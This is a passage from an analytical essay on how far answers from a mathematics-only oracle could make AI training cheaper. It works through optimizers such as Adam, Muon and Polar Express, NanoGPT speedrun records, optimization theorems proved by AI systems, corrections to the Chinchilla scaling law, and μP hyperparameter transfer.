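An engineer who knew this could put most of it into the question, by asking the oracle for a 4-by-4 scheme with at most 48 multiplications, real weights of only 0, 1 and −1, as few additions as possible, and a stated limit on how fast rounding errors grow. All of that is still algebra, so a mathematics-only rule would permit it. The traffic between two levels of memory is also a mathematical quantity, and FlashAttention's lower bound is a theorem about it. Answers to questions like these are much more likely than the value of ω to save an AI company money, though the questions look much less impressive.

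These answers would speed up the computation by constant factors, many of them only a few percent, with large gains only where the existing program was wasteful. The engineer would still have to build a kernel and time it on the machines that would run it, as AlphaEvolve did to find its 23% speedup.

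## Answers that improve the training method

A better optimizer lets a training run reach the same loss with fewer batches. Each batch avoided saves a forward pass, a backward pass and the traffic between chips, so the gain applies to nearly all of the run's chip time. For the example run of 176,000 chip-days, a 1.1-fold efficiency gain would free 16,000 chip-days, about nine times AlphaEvolve's 1% saving.

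### From gradient descent to Adam

Gradient descent changes every weight *w* by the rule

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*,

where *g* is the gradient for that weight and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss is 50*a*² + ½*b*². The gradients are 100*a* and *b*. With a learning rate above 0.02, each step throws *a* further past zero than it was before, and training diverges. With a learning rate of 0.01, *a* reaches zero in one step, but *b* shrinks by only 1% a step and needs about 460 steps to become a hundred times smaller. The steep direction limits the learning rate, and the shallow direction then takes most of the time.

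Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients:

*m* ← *βm* + (1 − *β*)*g*, then *w* ← *w* − *ηm*.

A typical *β* is 0.9. The average largely cancels components of the gradient that keep changing sign and preserves those that keep the same sign.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, also keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides by its square root:

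*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*², then *w* ← *w* − *η* *m* / (√*v* + *ε*).

The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. In the example, dividing by √*v* cancels the factor of 100, so both weights move at a similar speed. AdamW, the version most language-model developers have used, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which is called weight decay.

### Muon

Adam treats the weights as one long list, although most of them sit in matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, works on whole matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If a gradient matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones, an ordinary step changes the layer mostly in a few directions. Muon makes all the singular values roughly equal to 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. For each weight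 matrix *W* with gradient *G*, it does the following.

1. Update the momentum matrix: *M* ← *βM* + (1 − *β*)*G*.
2. Divide *M* by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result, *X*, has no singular value above 1.
3. Repeat *X* ← 1.5*X* − 0.5*XX*ᵀ*X* a few times, where *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped. This is the Newton–Schulz iteration.
4. Change the weights: *W* ← *W* − *ηX*.

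The third step works because *XX*ᵀ*X* has the same directions as *X*, with each singular value cubed. One round therefore turns every singular value *x* into 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*³, and repeating this pushes any starting value between 0 and 1 towards 1. For example, the momentum matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and the second step divides the matrix by √10. The table shows what happens next.

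| Round | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Diagonal entries | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.459 | 0.269 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.086 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The matrix approaches the one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adam would keep all four entries positive if the gradients were steady, while Muon reduces the diagonal entries to zero.

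Newton–Schulz multiplies small singular values by only 1.5 per round, so Jordan searched by trial and error for a faster polynomial and settled on 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. Five rounds of Newton–Schulz raise a singular value of 0.001 to 0.008, while five rounds of Jordan's polynomial raise it to 0.47. With his polynomial, the values never settle at 1, but training works despite the error. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, now uses his polynomial by default in Muon. It applies Muon only to the matrices in hidden layers and leaves the other weights to a method such as AdamW.

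The core of Muon is old mathematics. *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) notes that numerical analysts have spent decades on ways to compute this matrix, known as the polar factor, and that some parallel methods for finding singular values use it as a subroutine. Someone could have asked a mathematics-only oracle for the fastest way to compute a polar factor using only matrix products, and nothing in the question would have triggered a filter on subject matter. The computation became useful for AI when someone thought of applying it to gradients, which the question need not mention.

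### The best polynomial at every step

Jordan's search left a well-defined mathematical problem, which Amsel and colleagues solved. They assumed that all the singular values lie between some lower limit and 1, and found the sequence of polynomials that, for a given number of rounds, brings all of them as close to 1 as possible in the worst case.

They proved that no sequence of polynomials does better than one chosen greedily, where the first polynomial brings the starting interval as close to 1 as it can, the second does the same for the resulting interval, and so on. With a lower limit of 0.3 and polynomials that use only *x* and *x*³, like those in Newton–Schulz, the first polynomial is about 2.72*x* − 1.96*x*³. It sends every value from 0.3 to 1 into the range from 0.76 to 1.24. The second narrows the range to between 0.96 and 1.04, and the third brings everything within 0.0014 of 1.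 Newton–Schulz needs six rounds to bring 0.3 that close to 1.

The method, called Polar Express, normally uses polynomials that also have an *x*⁵ term. The best polynomials depend only on the starting interval, so a developer can compute them once and paste the coefficients into the code. Coefficients from an oracle could be pasted in the same way.

Amsel and colleagues trained GPT-2-Large, a model with 774 million parameters, on a billion tokens. Muon reached a loss of 3.398 with Jordan's polynomial and 3.340 with Polar Express, about 1.7% lower. That could be a large gain, because loss falls so slowly as compute increases that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*).

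The gain was much smaller in the heavily tuned NanoGPT speedrun. The target is GPT-2's loss, and every run uses eight H100 chips. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since January 2025. The table shows a selection, and several of the records combine more than one change.

| Main change | Record before and after (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of FlashAttention | 168.7 → 163.9 | 2.9% |
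| Polar Express | 149 → 148.6 | 0.3% |
| NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 141.5 → 140.7 | 0.6% |
| Learned vectors for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 104.9 → 99.3 | 5.3% |
| Algebraic rewrite of an attention component | 76.26 → 75.96 | 0.4% |
| More 8-bit arithmetic and smaller attention vectors | 73.8 → 67.8 | 8.1% |
| A large table of token sequences, a shallower model and other changes | 67.56 → 39.9 | 40.9% |
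| Hints retrieved from the training text | 39.9 → 6.7 | 83.2% |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a higher rough estimate of one second for Polar Express, which is still under 1%.

Brunborg set the last record in October 2026. The computers' ordinary processors had been mostly idle, so he used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other works that appear only a few times in the text, the hints reduce the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases. The idea needed no new theorem, and it cut the time by a larger fraction than the earlier records since January 2025 combined. It may be worth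 much less to a frontier developer, who mostly wants a model that can handle text nobody has written before.

Even a perfect solution to the polynomial problem would probably add little at larger scale. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 30-billion-parameter model with Muon and then with a version that computes the polar factor exactly, which takes much more computation. The exact version had only a slightly lower loss.

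### Optimizers found by experiment

A separate track of the speedrun fixes the model and the data and counts only training steps, so it compares optimizers. A tuned version of the Muon optimizer takes 3,325 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs in which AI agents worked on this track by themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result in these runs, with a best of 3,010 steps after the first 24 hours and 2,726 in the end.

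The successful agents mostly combined small changes. In an earlier experiment by Prime Intellect, they rescaled the matrix before Newton–Schulz, gave attention layers their own learning rate, and changed the momentum schedule. A mathematics-only oracle could suggest any of these changes, but the agents found out which to keep by training the model repeatedly.

### How the gain changes with model size

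On the same track, AdamW takes 5,625 steps, which makes Muon look 1.7 times as fast. Such figures are common in papers on new optimizers, and many are too high because the researchers did not tune AdamW properly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made training up to twice as fast by changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model.

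They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. The best alternatives, including Muon and a method called SOAP, all used whole matrices. SOAP rotates the gradient so that its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, then runs something like Adam. To reach the same loss as the best alternatives, AdamW would have needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters, where the alternatives no longer improved scores on standard tests. From a curve fitted to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

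If that trend held, better optimizers would be of almost no use to frontier developers. But Qiu and colleagues found a gain of about 1.4 at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their explanation is that the learning rate has to change with the model's width, and that the right change depends on the optimizer. One can calculate the right change by requiring a single step to change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

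Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, *η*. In a layer with *d* inputs, the *d* changes tend to add up, so the output moves by about *ηd*, and the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/*d*. Muon's update has singular values of 1, so it changes the length of a typical input vector by a fixed proportion at most. In a square layer, the output moves by about *η* regardless of width, so the learning rate should stay the same. A developer who makes a model eight times as wide and applies Adam's rule to Muon ends up with a learning rate eight times too low. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the settings wrongly, the gain quickly vanished as the models grew.

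This rule comes from a theory of infinitely wide networks and is one of the clearest cases of abstract mathematics changing how people train models. The rule doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Wen and colleagues had tuned the learning rate directly at several sizes. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers point to weight decay as another cause.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that in many layers of a modern model, doubling all the weights leaves the output almost unchanged, so only the direction of the weight matrix matters. If we treat every update *u* as random noise, each step at learning rate *η* adds about *η*²|*u*|² to the squared size of the matrix, and weight decay of strength *λ* removes about 2*ηλ* times that squared size. The two balance when the squared size is *η*|*u*|²/(2*λ*),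 and each step then turns the matrix by an angle of about √(2*ηλ*). Weight decay therefore works mainly as an indirect control on how fast the matrix turns.

Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of each weight matrix and each update, so the learning rate alone sets the angle by which the matrix turns. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay again gained about 10% over AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball gained 20 to 30%. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

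*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing only the learning rate from step to step can reproduce much of Hyperball's behaviour. The gain seems to come from the size of the steps rather than a better direction. It is no less useful for that, but it suggests that some of the improvement researchers credit to new optimizers comes from better learning-rate scheduling.

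Khona and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW and remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW got worse. Larger batches matter because they let more chips work at once. A run on 3 trillion tokens takes 120,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens and 40,000 with batches of 75 million, so a company with enough chips could finish much sooner with the same amount of arithmetic. Test scores were more mixed. On the largest model, Muon raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8.

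These results make the earlier prediction for 7 billion parameters look too pessimistic. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate curve for each optimizer and found that very different combinations of constants and exponents matched the same runs almost equally well. Such a curve can describe small models accurately and still be badly wrong about large ones, which is a reason to distrust the prediction.

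An optimizer's time per step also matters. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on small models with one chip. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons when both optimizers saw the same data. On language, however, AdamW won when both had the same time, because a basic implementation of Muon took up more than half the training time. Well-written code can bring this overhead below 10%, and the overhead matters less with larger batches.

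For models of about a billion parameters, replacing AdamW probably gives a gain of a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. Muon also works at much larger sizes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But nobody has published a comparison at that size with both optimizers carefully tuned, because each tuning run would cost as much as training a frontier model.

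### Theorems that AI systems have proved

AI systems have proved several theorems about optimization. Most concern convex functions, which have a single valley. A straight line between any two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph. The theorems also usually assume that the function is *L*-smooth, meaning its slope changes at a rate of at most *L*. In the two-weight example, *L* is 100.

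In an early case from August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro extended human mathematicians' result about gradient descent. Gradient descent on such a function lowers the loss at every step if the learning rate is below 2/*L*. The first version of their paper proved that, for learning rates up to 1/*L*, each step also lowers the loss by no more than the step before. Given that version, GPT-5 Pro proved the same for rates up to 1.5/*L*, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) recounts.

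Let *g* and *g*′ be the gradients at two successive points, and let *d* = *g* − *g*′. Standard inequalities show that the first step lowers the loss by at least *η* *g*·*g*′ + |*d*|²/(2*L*), and the second by at most *η*|*g*′|². The first decrease therefore exceeds the second by at least *η* *g*′·*d* + |*d*|²/(2*L*). Another standard inequality shows that *η* *g*′·*d* is at least (1/*L* − *η*)|*d*|². The difference between the decreases is therefore at least (1.5/*L* − *η*)|*d*|², which is never negative if *η* is at most 1.5/*L*.

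The human mathematicians had already gone further in the later version of their paper, *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025), which proves the result for learning rates up to 1.75/*L* and shows that it can fail between 1.75/*L* and 2/*L*. Neither proof is a reason to choose a different learning rate, because the loss falls at every step whether or not the result holds.

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a form of momentum that brings the loss within about 1/*k*² of its minimum after *k* steps, where ordinary gradient descent guarantees only about 1/*k*. But when many settings of the weights give the same minimum loss, this guarantee doesn't rule out the weights drifting among them indefinitely. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025) settled the question by proving that the weights converge to a single point. ChatGPT found much of the proof, while the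 human researchers supplied a known argument for a continuous version of the problem and discarded ChatGPT's mistakes. The proof leaves the algorithm as it was, so developers have nothing to change.

Several results from 2026 are impossibility proofs, including one about gradient descent. *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I* (2023) had shown that gradient descent can beat its usual rate without momentum by mixing long and short steps in the right order. With the best such schedule, the error after *k* steps shrinks as about 1/*k*^1.27. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 10,000 steps at the ordinary rate, 1,400 with this schedule and 100 with Nesterov's method. *Peppy* (2026) reports that Ma and Chen, using GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, proved that no schedule fixed in advance can match Nesterov's method, and that Ye and Liu then strengthened the bound with the same model.

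GPT-5.6 Sol Pro also proved a limit for methods that can measure the loss but not its gradient. With *d* weights, such a method needs close to *d*² measurements in the worst case, or around a million for a thousand weights. In *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, Kerger (2026) credits the model, not himself, with solving the problem. A proof checker has confirmed the argument. Language-model developers compute gradients, so the limit doesn't apply to their methods.

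Another agent, described in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), proved limits on the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimizes a function while keeping the solution inside a given region. This result is closer to current practice because Scion, a relative of Muon, uses the same kind of step. But the theorem assumes a convex function and doesn't lead to new settings for Scion.

AI systems have also begun to work on functions with more than one valley. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) studies a problem in which the average loss over unlimited data has no bad valleys. The researchers had suspected since 2021 that such valleys could appear when the data were finite. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol ran experiments that convinced them, and it then proposed where to look for the valleys and drafted much of the proof. The theorem shows that theorists can't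 assume the loss on finite data has no bad valleys just because the loss on unlimited data has none, but it doesn't offer a better way to train.

None of these theorems supplied a new update rule or gave AI companies a reason to change their training code. They do show that current AI systems can settle research questions about optimization, sometimes with little human help. An oracle could probably prove hundreds more like them without making a frontier model noticeably cheaper to train.

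### What a useful theorem would look like

Even tiny neural networks break the main assumption of convex theory. Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right answer is the input itself. The loss is (*ab* − 1)², which is 0 at *a* = *b* = 1 and at *a* = *b* = −1, but 1 at the point halfway between them. The loss therefore has two separate valleys and is not convex.

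The constant *L* is also a problem. In convex theory it is fixed, and one chooses the learning rate to suit it. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks by plain gradient descent and found that the steepest curvature usually rises until it reaches about 2/*η* and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. A theorem about learning rates below 2/*L* is of little use here, because *L* changes during training in response to the learning rate.

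Convex theory can still be a good guide to training. Fabian Schaipp and colleagues found in 2025 that a bound from convex optimization closely matches how the loss of real language models responds to different learning-rate schedules, including the sharp drop in loss when the learning rate falls at the end of a run. They used the bound to choose better learning rates for models with 124 and 210 million parameters. Nobody has fully explained why the theory works so well when its assumptions don't hold for these models.

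Most convergence theorems also describe performance on the worst function in a large class, and they often leave out constant factors. They are too coarse to help developers with the choice they face, between optimizers that differ by a factor of 1.1 or 1.4. Two methods with the same guaranteed rate can differ in cost by millions of dollars.

The mathematics that did reach training code started from a simplified picture of training but ended in something a programmer could type in and test within a day. Polar Express produced coefficients, the theory of wide networks produced a formula for the learning rate, and the analysis of weight decay led to Hyperball.

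A more ambitious theorem would use quantities measurable in a short training run, such as the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradients, to give the update rule that lowers the loss fastest for a given amount of arithmetic. It would include explicit constants and predict how the best settings change as the model grows. A developer could pose the question to a mathematics-only oracle as a problem about random matrices with a stated distribution, without mentioning neural networks. But the developer would have to supply that distribution, and an error in it could lead them to choose the wrong optimizer even if the theorem were correct.

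## Answers from learning theory

Learning theory is the study of how much data and compute a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and why. A better optimizer lets a model learn more from each batch. A developer could instead use an answer from learning theory to choose the model's size, the amount of training text and the training settings before paying for the run.

The oldest kind of answer is a guarantee. Suppose a learner has *H* possible rules to choose from, one of which is always right, and it picks any rule that fits all the examples so far. With

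(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

independent examples, the chance that its rule is wrong on more than a share *ε* of new cases is at most *δ*. A model with 10¹¹ weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹² possible settings, so ln *H* is about 1.1 × 10¹². For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ examples, eleven times the number of tokens in the example run. The guarantee holds for every kind of data, so it takes no advantage of the regularities of language. In practice neural networks learn better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out. They are optimistic about theory, but they concede that it still plays little role in everyday practice.

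### The formula developers use

Developers plan large runs with a scaling law, which they fit to the results of many smaller runs. The usual form is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The term with *N* is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss that comes from limited data. *E* is what would remain with an unlimited amount of both.

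The best-known version of this law, now superseded, comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, fitted the formula to the results, and built a model called Chinchilla based on the whole study. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the formula's published values fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded *β* to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens.

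| | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 correction | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

The optimum is about 70 tokens per parameter under the 2022 numbers but about 20 under the corrected ones, which agrees with the team's two other methods and with how they trained Chinchilla. By the corrected formula, using 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale takes about 17% more compute for the same loss. DeepMind wasted more compute on its earlier model Gopher, when it had no good formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the corrected formula implies that a better balance of the two could have reached the same loss with half the compute. DeepMind learned how to balance them from hundreds of experiments, not from a theorem.

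Researchers still use the Chinchilla methods, although the methods' faults are now better known. In the most popular method, researchers train models of different sizes with the same compute and fit a parabola to their losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in this method. Another method fits all five constants at once. The standard procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), is to run this fit from 4,500 starting points and keep the best result.

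The fitted constants also depend on the choice of training runs. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, *N* and *D* rise together and the fit can hardly separate their effects. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two sets of runs on the same Wikipedia text gave values for *A* of about 4.3 million and 239. On Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model, the paper reports a *β* of 0.874, about three times the Chinchilla value. The constants aren't universal, so a developer who changes the data has to measure them again.

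### A smaller constant or a better exponent

Suppose an oracle's answer led to a training method that halved *B*. With *β* = 0.28, the new data term at *D* tokens equals the old one at 2^(1/0.28) × *D* tokens, or about 12 times as many. A developer could therefore train a model of the same size to the same loss on a twelfth of the text. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, this is a 12-fold efficiency gain at every scale. With the corrected exponent of 0.3658, the gain is 6.6-fold.

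The loss itself would seem to change little. For the example run, with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.93, of which the data term makes up 0.037. Halving *B* with the same budget would lower the loss by about 1%.

The benefit of an increase in *β* is harder to estimate. If *β* rose from 0.28 to 0.30 and *B* stayed the same, the old method would need 8.5 times as much data to match the new one trained on 10¹³ tokens. But *B* is the data term for a training set of one token, so keeping it the same assumes that the two methods perform equally well at that size. That is far outside the range people measure, and there is no reason to expect the methods to agree there. A more realistic assumption is that they perform equally well in a small test with a billion tokens. The table shows how many times as much data the old method would then need to match the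 new one.

| Tokens used by the new method | *β* rises from 0.28 to 0.30 | *β* rises from 0.28 to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10¹³ | 1.9 | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2.3 | 18 |

OpenAI's *gpt oss* reports that the company's open-weight models were trained on "trillions of tokens", so the third row is close to what developers now do. A tenfold gain at that scale would be enormous, but the billion-token test would show no gain. Theory could help most here, because a proof that one method has a better exponent would give developers a reason to keep testing an idea that looks useless on small models.

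### What the floor limits

*E* is above zero because no predictor can determine which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. A loss of 1.82 equals the uncertainty of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. The example run would end within 6% of that floor, but this does not necessarily mean that language models have little left to gain.

That would be a mistake, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens aren't important. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and its success depends on one of them, where the writer chooses the right lemma. A model that raises its probability for that token from 1% to 50% becomes far more useful, but its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.004.

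A model that predicts text better can also give worse answers. If 60% of students in a set of exam scripts solve a problem correctly, the best predictor of those scripts gives the right answer a probability of 60% and has a loss of 0.67 at that point. A model that is nearly certain of the right answer has a higher loss on the scripts, but anyone who wants the problem solved would prefer it.

Reinforcement learning exploits this difference, since it rewards good answers and not accurate prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The company's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again. According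 to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's own code, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76. (These figures are for different text, so they can't be compared with the 1.82 above.)

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining loss would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. The same would probably happen if *E* became the obstacle. A theorem about the scaling law could make pretraining much cheaper, but the law has no term for progress from reinforcement learning.

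### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Hyperparameter transfer is the clearest case in which abstract theory has saved compute. Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The best values change with a model's size, and training a frontier model ten times to find them would be too expensive. The rule for scaling Adam's learning rate with a model's width comes from maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu published in 2021 as part of the *Tensor Programs* series of papers.

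The argument starts with what happens to a network as its layers become infinitely wide. The weights are random at the start of training, so each output of a layer with *d* inputs is a sum of *d* random terms that partly cancel. This sum grows as √*d* unless the weights shrink as 1/√*d*. When theorists applied this rule to every layer and let the width go to infinity, they found that the individual weights and the features (the quantities that the hidden layers compute from the input) barely changed during training. The many tiny changes still added up to a large change in the output, so such a network can fit data, but it never learns better features than the random ones it started with. Simon and colleagues explain the remedy, which is essentially to shrink the final layer's weights as 1/*d* instead. The output then starts close to zero, and the earlier layers have to change noticeably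 to affect it.

μP turns this idea into rules for every layer. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) lists three requirements from which one can derive them. As the width grows, the inputs to each layer's neurons must keep a constant size at the start, the network's output must keep a constant size during training, and so must the features. Each requirement becomes an equation for the power of the width by which to scale the initial weights or the learning rate. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) credits Yang and Hu with showing that only one such scheme lets the network learn features as strongly as possible.

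If a developer follows these rules, a narrow model and a wide one both approximate the same infinitely wide network, so their best learning rates should be about the same once the developer adjusts for width. For instance, if the best Adam learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.008 at a width of 256, it should be about 0.008 × 256/8,192, or 0.00025, at a width of 8,192.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, which beat the published results for the original GPT-3 of that size. On the same amount of text, a trial at 40 million parameters takes about 0.6% as much compute as one at 6.7 billion, so even a long search uses relatively little.

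Besides the learning rate, developers can carry over its schedule and the initial size of the weights. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, transfer less reliably. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a particle physics paper that used μP to reduce tuning, reports that the method generally doesn't work for these settings. Recent research summarized in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) finds that μP helps mainly early in training, and that developers must adjust weight decay to extend the benefit.

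Developers can also manage without theory by finding the best learning rate for several small models, fitting a curve, and extrapolating. This takes little compute, and μP should be compared with it rather than with tuning at full size, so the real saving is smaller than the 7% figure suggests. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that changing only the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into vectors made the standard setup's settings transfer essentially as well as μP's. Developers may therefore need much less than the full theory.

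The proofs lag behind the practice too. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths came in 2026. That proof covers only networks without the nonlinear steps that make real ones useful. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that it remains difficult to explain rigorously when μP works. An oracle could well supply that explanation, and it could derive the scaling rules for each new architecture in minutes, without seeing any training text. But μP shows only how the learning rate should change with width. The 0.008 in the example has to come from training a small model on real data.

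### Does more data always help?

AI systems have already solved open problems in learning theory. One concerns whether a learner's average performance always improves with more data, a property called learning-curve monotonicity. This property can fail when the true distribution of the data is not among those the learner considers. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) asked whether it holds when the true distribution is among them and the learner uses maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

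Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, present proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro for several important cases. The simplest is a bell curve with a known mean of zero and an unknown variance. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average of the squared observations. The error is the extra loss on new data from using the estimated curve instead of the true one. With *n* observations, where *n* is at least 3, the average error is ½(*ψ*(*n*/2) − ln(*n*/2) + *n*/(*n* − 2) − 1), where *ψ* is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. The average error is infinite with one or two observations, because the estimated variance can be so close to zero that ordinary new data look almost impossible. It is 1.32 with three observations, 0.36 with four, 0.073 with ten and 0.005 with a hundred. The model proved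 that the average error never goes up, and that each new observation helps less than the one before.

The humans contributed little of the mathematics. An unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro, asked about a single variable, proved the result for any number of variables. The public version then solved the same problem on its first attempt, and three short follow-up questions such as "what about reverse KL?" led it to the other core results. Sellke and Yin checked the proofs, corrected one reversed inequality that did not affect the conclusions, and wrote the introduction.

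The theorems changed nothing in the training of language models. Developers already knew from experience that more text usually helps, and a transformer surely cannot represent the true distribution of human writing exactly. Sellke and Yin describe the research on scaling laws as "largely orthogonal" to their setting. The two differ in how fast error falls as data grows. For the bell curve, the error soon falls almost exactly as 1/(2*n*) with *n* observations, so doubling the data halves it. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, halving the data term for language takes 6.6 times the data.

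The problem was attractive because mathematicians had already stated it precisely, as with the theorem about bad valleys in the loss on finite data. But a question that would matter to an AI company, such as why one architecture learns language from less text than another, has no agreed mathematical statement.

### Theory in place of experiments

A mathematics-only oracle would be much more consequential if it could fill that gap, for example by producing a theory that predicts a model's final loss from descriptions of the model and its training method. Testing a single design with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the entire compute budget of the example run would cover 125 such tests. With the theory, a developer could compare a million designs by calculation and train only the best. Experiments would largely stop limiting the speed of research. Simon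 and colleagues want a theory of roughly this kind. Their goals include replacing trial and error in model design with reliable principles, and developing tools that predict how the choice of dataset affects a model.

One can object that no theory can determine which design is best without assumptions about the data. Suppose one learner always predicts that the next bit in a sequence will repeat the last, and another always predicts that it will change. Averaged over all possible sequences, each is right half the time, but either can be better on sequences with a particular structure. The oracle receives only abstract questions, so it doesn't have the text that determines which design is best.

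In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the scaling exponent for limited data from just two numbers that describe the text, *b* and *γ*. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, as *n*^(−*b*). When the model sees the *n* preceding tokens, its uncertainty about the next token exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks as *n*^(−*γ*).

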